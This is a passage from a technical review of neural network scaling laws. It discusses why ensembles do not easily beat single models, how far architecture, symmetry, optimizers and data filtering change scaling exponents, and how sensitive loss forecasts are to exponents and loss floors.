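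The pairs did not win easily, which is a problem for the simplest versions of averaging and interference. If layers made random errors and features overlapped at random, two models with different starting weights would make independent mistakes. Averaging them would then halve both the width term and the depth term, whereas doubling the parameters of one model at the best shape removes only 21 percent of their sum. The 1/m and 1/ℓ laws could still hold if the overlaps and layer errors reflect real patterns in text, which every model learns similarly, but then the errors would have to shrink for some reason other than random cancellation.

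The results also count against random fluctuations from the starting weights as the main cause. If they were the main cause, the disagreement between models should fall as 1/m, or about N^(−1/3) if width and depth grow together. Across 72 comparisons of public models and 35 settings of the byte-level models, the disagreement fell much more slowly, with exponents of 0.08 to 0.20.

The shared part of the loss fell faster, with exponents of 0.17 to 0.33, so independent errors make up a growing share of what remains. If both trends continue, ensembles will eventually beat single models of the same total size. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues already saw this in some specialized data, such as chess games and chemical formulas, where the models disagreed more. Kim and colleagues saw it when models were trained repeatedly on the same small amount of text. How soon ensembles would win on ordinary text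 depends on the irreducible loss, which is poorly known.

A further experiment shows that models make more similar errors when they share part of their training. Some of the byte-level models began as one model and separated partway through training, then saw the same remaining data in different orders. By the fitted curve, models that separate halfway disagree about 63 percent less than fully independent models. The layers of one network share their entire training history, which is one more reason to doubt that their errors are independent.

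### Exponent or constant?

Theories also differ on whether engineers can change the exponent. If the data or a universal mechanism determines it, a better design should save the same fraction of compute at every scale, whereas if the design affects it, the fraction saved should grow with scale.

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, ran this test on language models. They trained eight designs at compute budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 operations and tuned the training settings separately for each design. One modification, the boundary operator, rescales the vector between groups of layers and adds back the output of the first group. Another, model growth, adds copies of the middle layers partway through training. The table shows how many times more compute a standard transformer needed to reach the same loss.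 The last column is calculated from the two ratios.

| Design | Ratio at 10^18 | Ratio at 10^20 | Implied rise in the compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| More layers, no operator | 1.08 | 1.08 | none |
| Boundary operator | 1.12 | 1.25 | about 2% |
| Operator and more layers | 1.19 | 1.34 | about 3% |
| Operator and model growth | 1.30 | 1.55 | about 4% |

The saving grows in three of the four designs, so architecture can change the exponent, but only slightly. A 4 percent rise would take a compute exponent from 0.155 to 0.161, which is less than the gap between published fits. Sharing weights between repeated layers changed only the constant, as Liu and Gore had predicted for looped models.

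Small differences in exponent still add up over a long enough range. On a second dataset, Chen and colleagues estimated that growth saves a factor of 1.6 at 10^20 operations and project a factor of 2.7 at 10^25. They checked the curve with a 7.4-billion-parameter model at eight times the largest budget used in the fit, and its loss was 0.03 nats below the forecast. They also found that the boundary operator lost its advantage in exponent when trained with the standard model's settings. Some earlier findings that a design affects only the constant may therefore reflect poor tuning.

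The effect can be much larger outside language. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four kinds of network on the same 34 million examples to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. The network without built-in symmetry had a size exponent of 0.28. The three that built in the effects of rotation, in increasing detail, had exponents of 0.39, 0.52 and 0.82. Halving the loss would take about 12 times as many parameters with an exponent of 0.28 and 2.3 times as many with an exponent of 0.82.

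The data alone can't determine the exponent in general. A lower intrinsic dimension doesn't easily explain the difference in exponents, because rotations account for only three of the roughly 3n dimensions of a molecule with n atoms. Adding a training penalty to teach the plain network about symmetry left its compute exponent unchanged. Language has no comparably exact symmetry that designers know how to build in, which may be why changes to transformers have had small effects.

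Among experiments on optimizers, the largest change in exponent comes from Ramani and Jain's simplified networks, not from language models. Chen and colleagues cite work in which Muon, with properly scaled settings, was about 40 percent more compute-efficient than AdamW at every scale, which is a change in the constant rather than the exponent. Barkeshli and colleagues found a higher size exponent with settings adjusted to width, but those runs also differed from the standard ones in context length and batch size, so one can't attribute the difference to the settings alone.

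Choosing better training data was once the main hope for escaping the power law. In 2022 Ben Sorscher and colleagues argued that discarding redundant examples could make error fall faster than a power law in dataset size, and they reported encouraging results for image classifiers. The evidence for text is more modest. *Coupled Scaling* (2026), a collection of results on what changes exponents, cites a 2022 comparison of translation models in which filtering the data left the data exponent mostly stable and adding machine-translated text made it worse. When Chen and colleagues switched from general web pages to a more educational selection, performance on downstream tests improved by a constant factor, and model growth improved the exponent by a similar amount on both datasets. Ordinary filtering therefore seems to improve performance without changing the exponent, although the drastic simplification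 to token pairs did change the size exponent.

### Extending the curve

The table compares what the explanations imply for a model with 1,000 times as many parameters. The numbers are fractions of the loss due to limited size, given enough data and training.

| Explanation | Loss left at 1,000 times the size | What would change the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns alone | Anything from almost none to almost all | No prediction |
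| Averaging and interference, with fixed exponents | 0.10 at the best shape | Adding only width or only depth makes it level off |
| Long tail, with a frequency exponent of 1.24 | 0.19 | A finite list of units makes it fall faster near the end |
| Entropy of text, with β = 0.8 | At least 0.18 | Slower growth of information in long texts removes the limit |
| Smooth function in 90 dimensions | At most 0.74 | Special structure in the function makes it fall faster |
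| Power-law spectrum | 0.09 if a = 0.348 | A finite number of directions makes it drop to zero |
| Softmax | No prediction for size; 1,000 times the training leaves 0.10 of the training loss | Scores close to their targets make it fall faster |

The differences look large as fractions but are small in nats. The 1.6-billion-parameter example had a size-limited loss of 0.28 nats. At ten times the size, fixed exponents would leave 0.13 nats of that loss and the long tail would leave 0.16. At 1,000 times the size, the two predictions would still differ by less than 0.03 nats. A forecast of the test loss can therefore be fairly accurate even if the theory behind it is wrong, as long as the floor is right.

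Forecasts of the size needed to reach a given loss are much more sensitive to the exponent and the loss floor. Cutting the size-limited loss to a quarter takes 64 times as many parameters if the exponent is 1/3, and about 320 times as many if it is 0.24. An error of a few hundredths of a nat in the floor matters just as much, because the remaining size-limited loss is itself only a few hundredths of a nat.

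The form of the equation adds to the uncertainty. *ArchSpace* (2026) tested formulas on two more families of models and found, as Videau and colleagues had, that one coupling size and data fit the losses better than a sum of separate terms. The coupling exponents were 0.51 and 0.40, where 1 would mean no coupling. Forecasters who extend each term separately may therefore misjudge what happens when developers increase size and data together, as they usually do.

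Any such forecast also assumes that the recipe stays fixed. The measured changes in architecture barely alter the slope of the curve, but over several orders of magnitude of scale they can reduce the compute needed by more than half, and ensembles may eventually make better use of additional parameters. With a fixed recipe, most of the departures the theories allow would make the reducible loss fall faster than a power law. The main exception is growth in only one dimension. If a model's loss levels off earlier than forecast, the cause is therefore more likely to be its shape, training or data supply than a lack of further patterns to learn.
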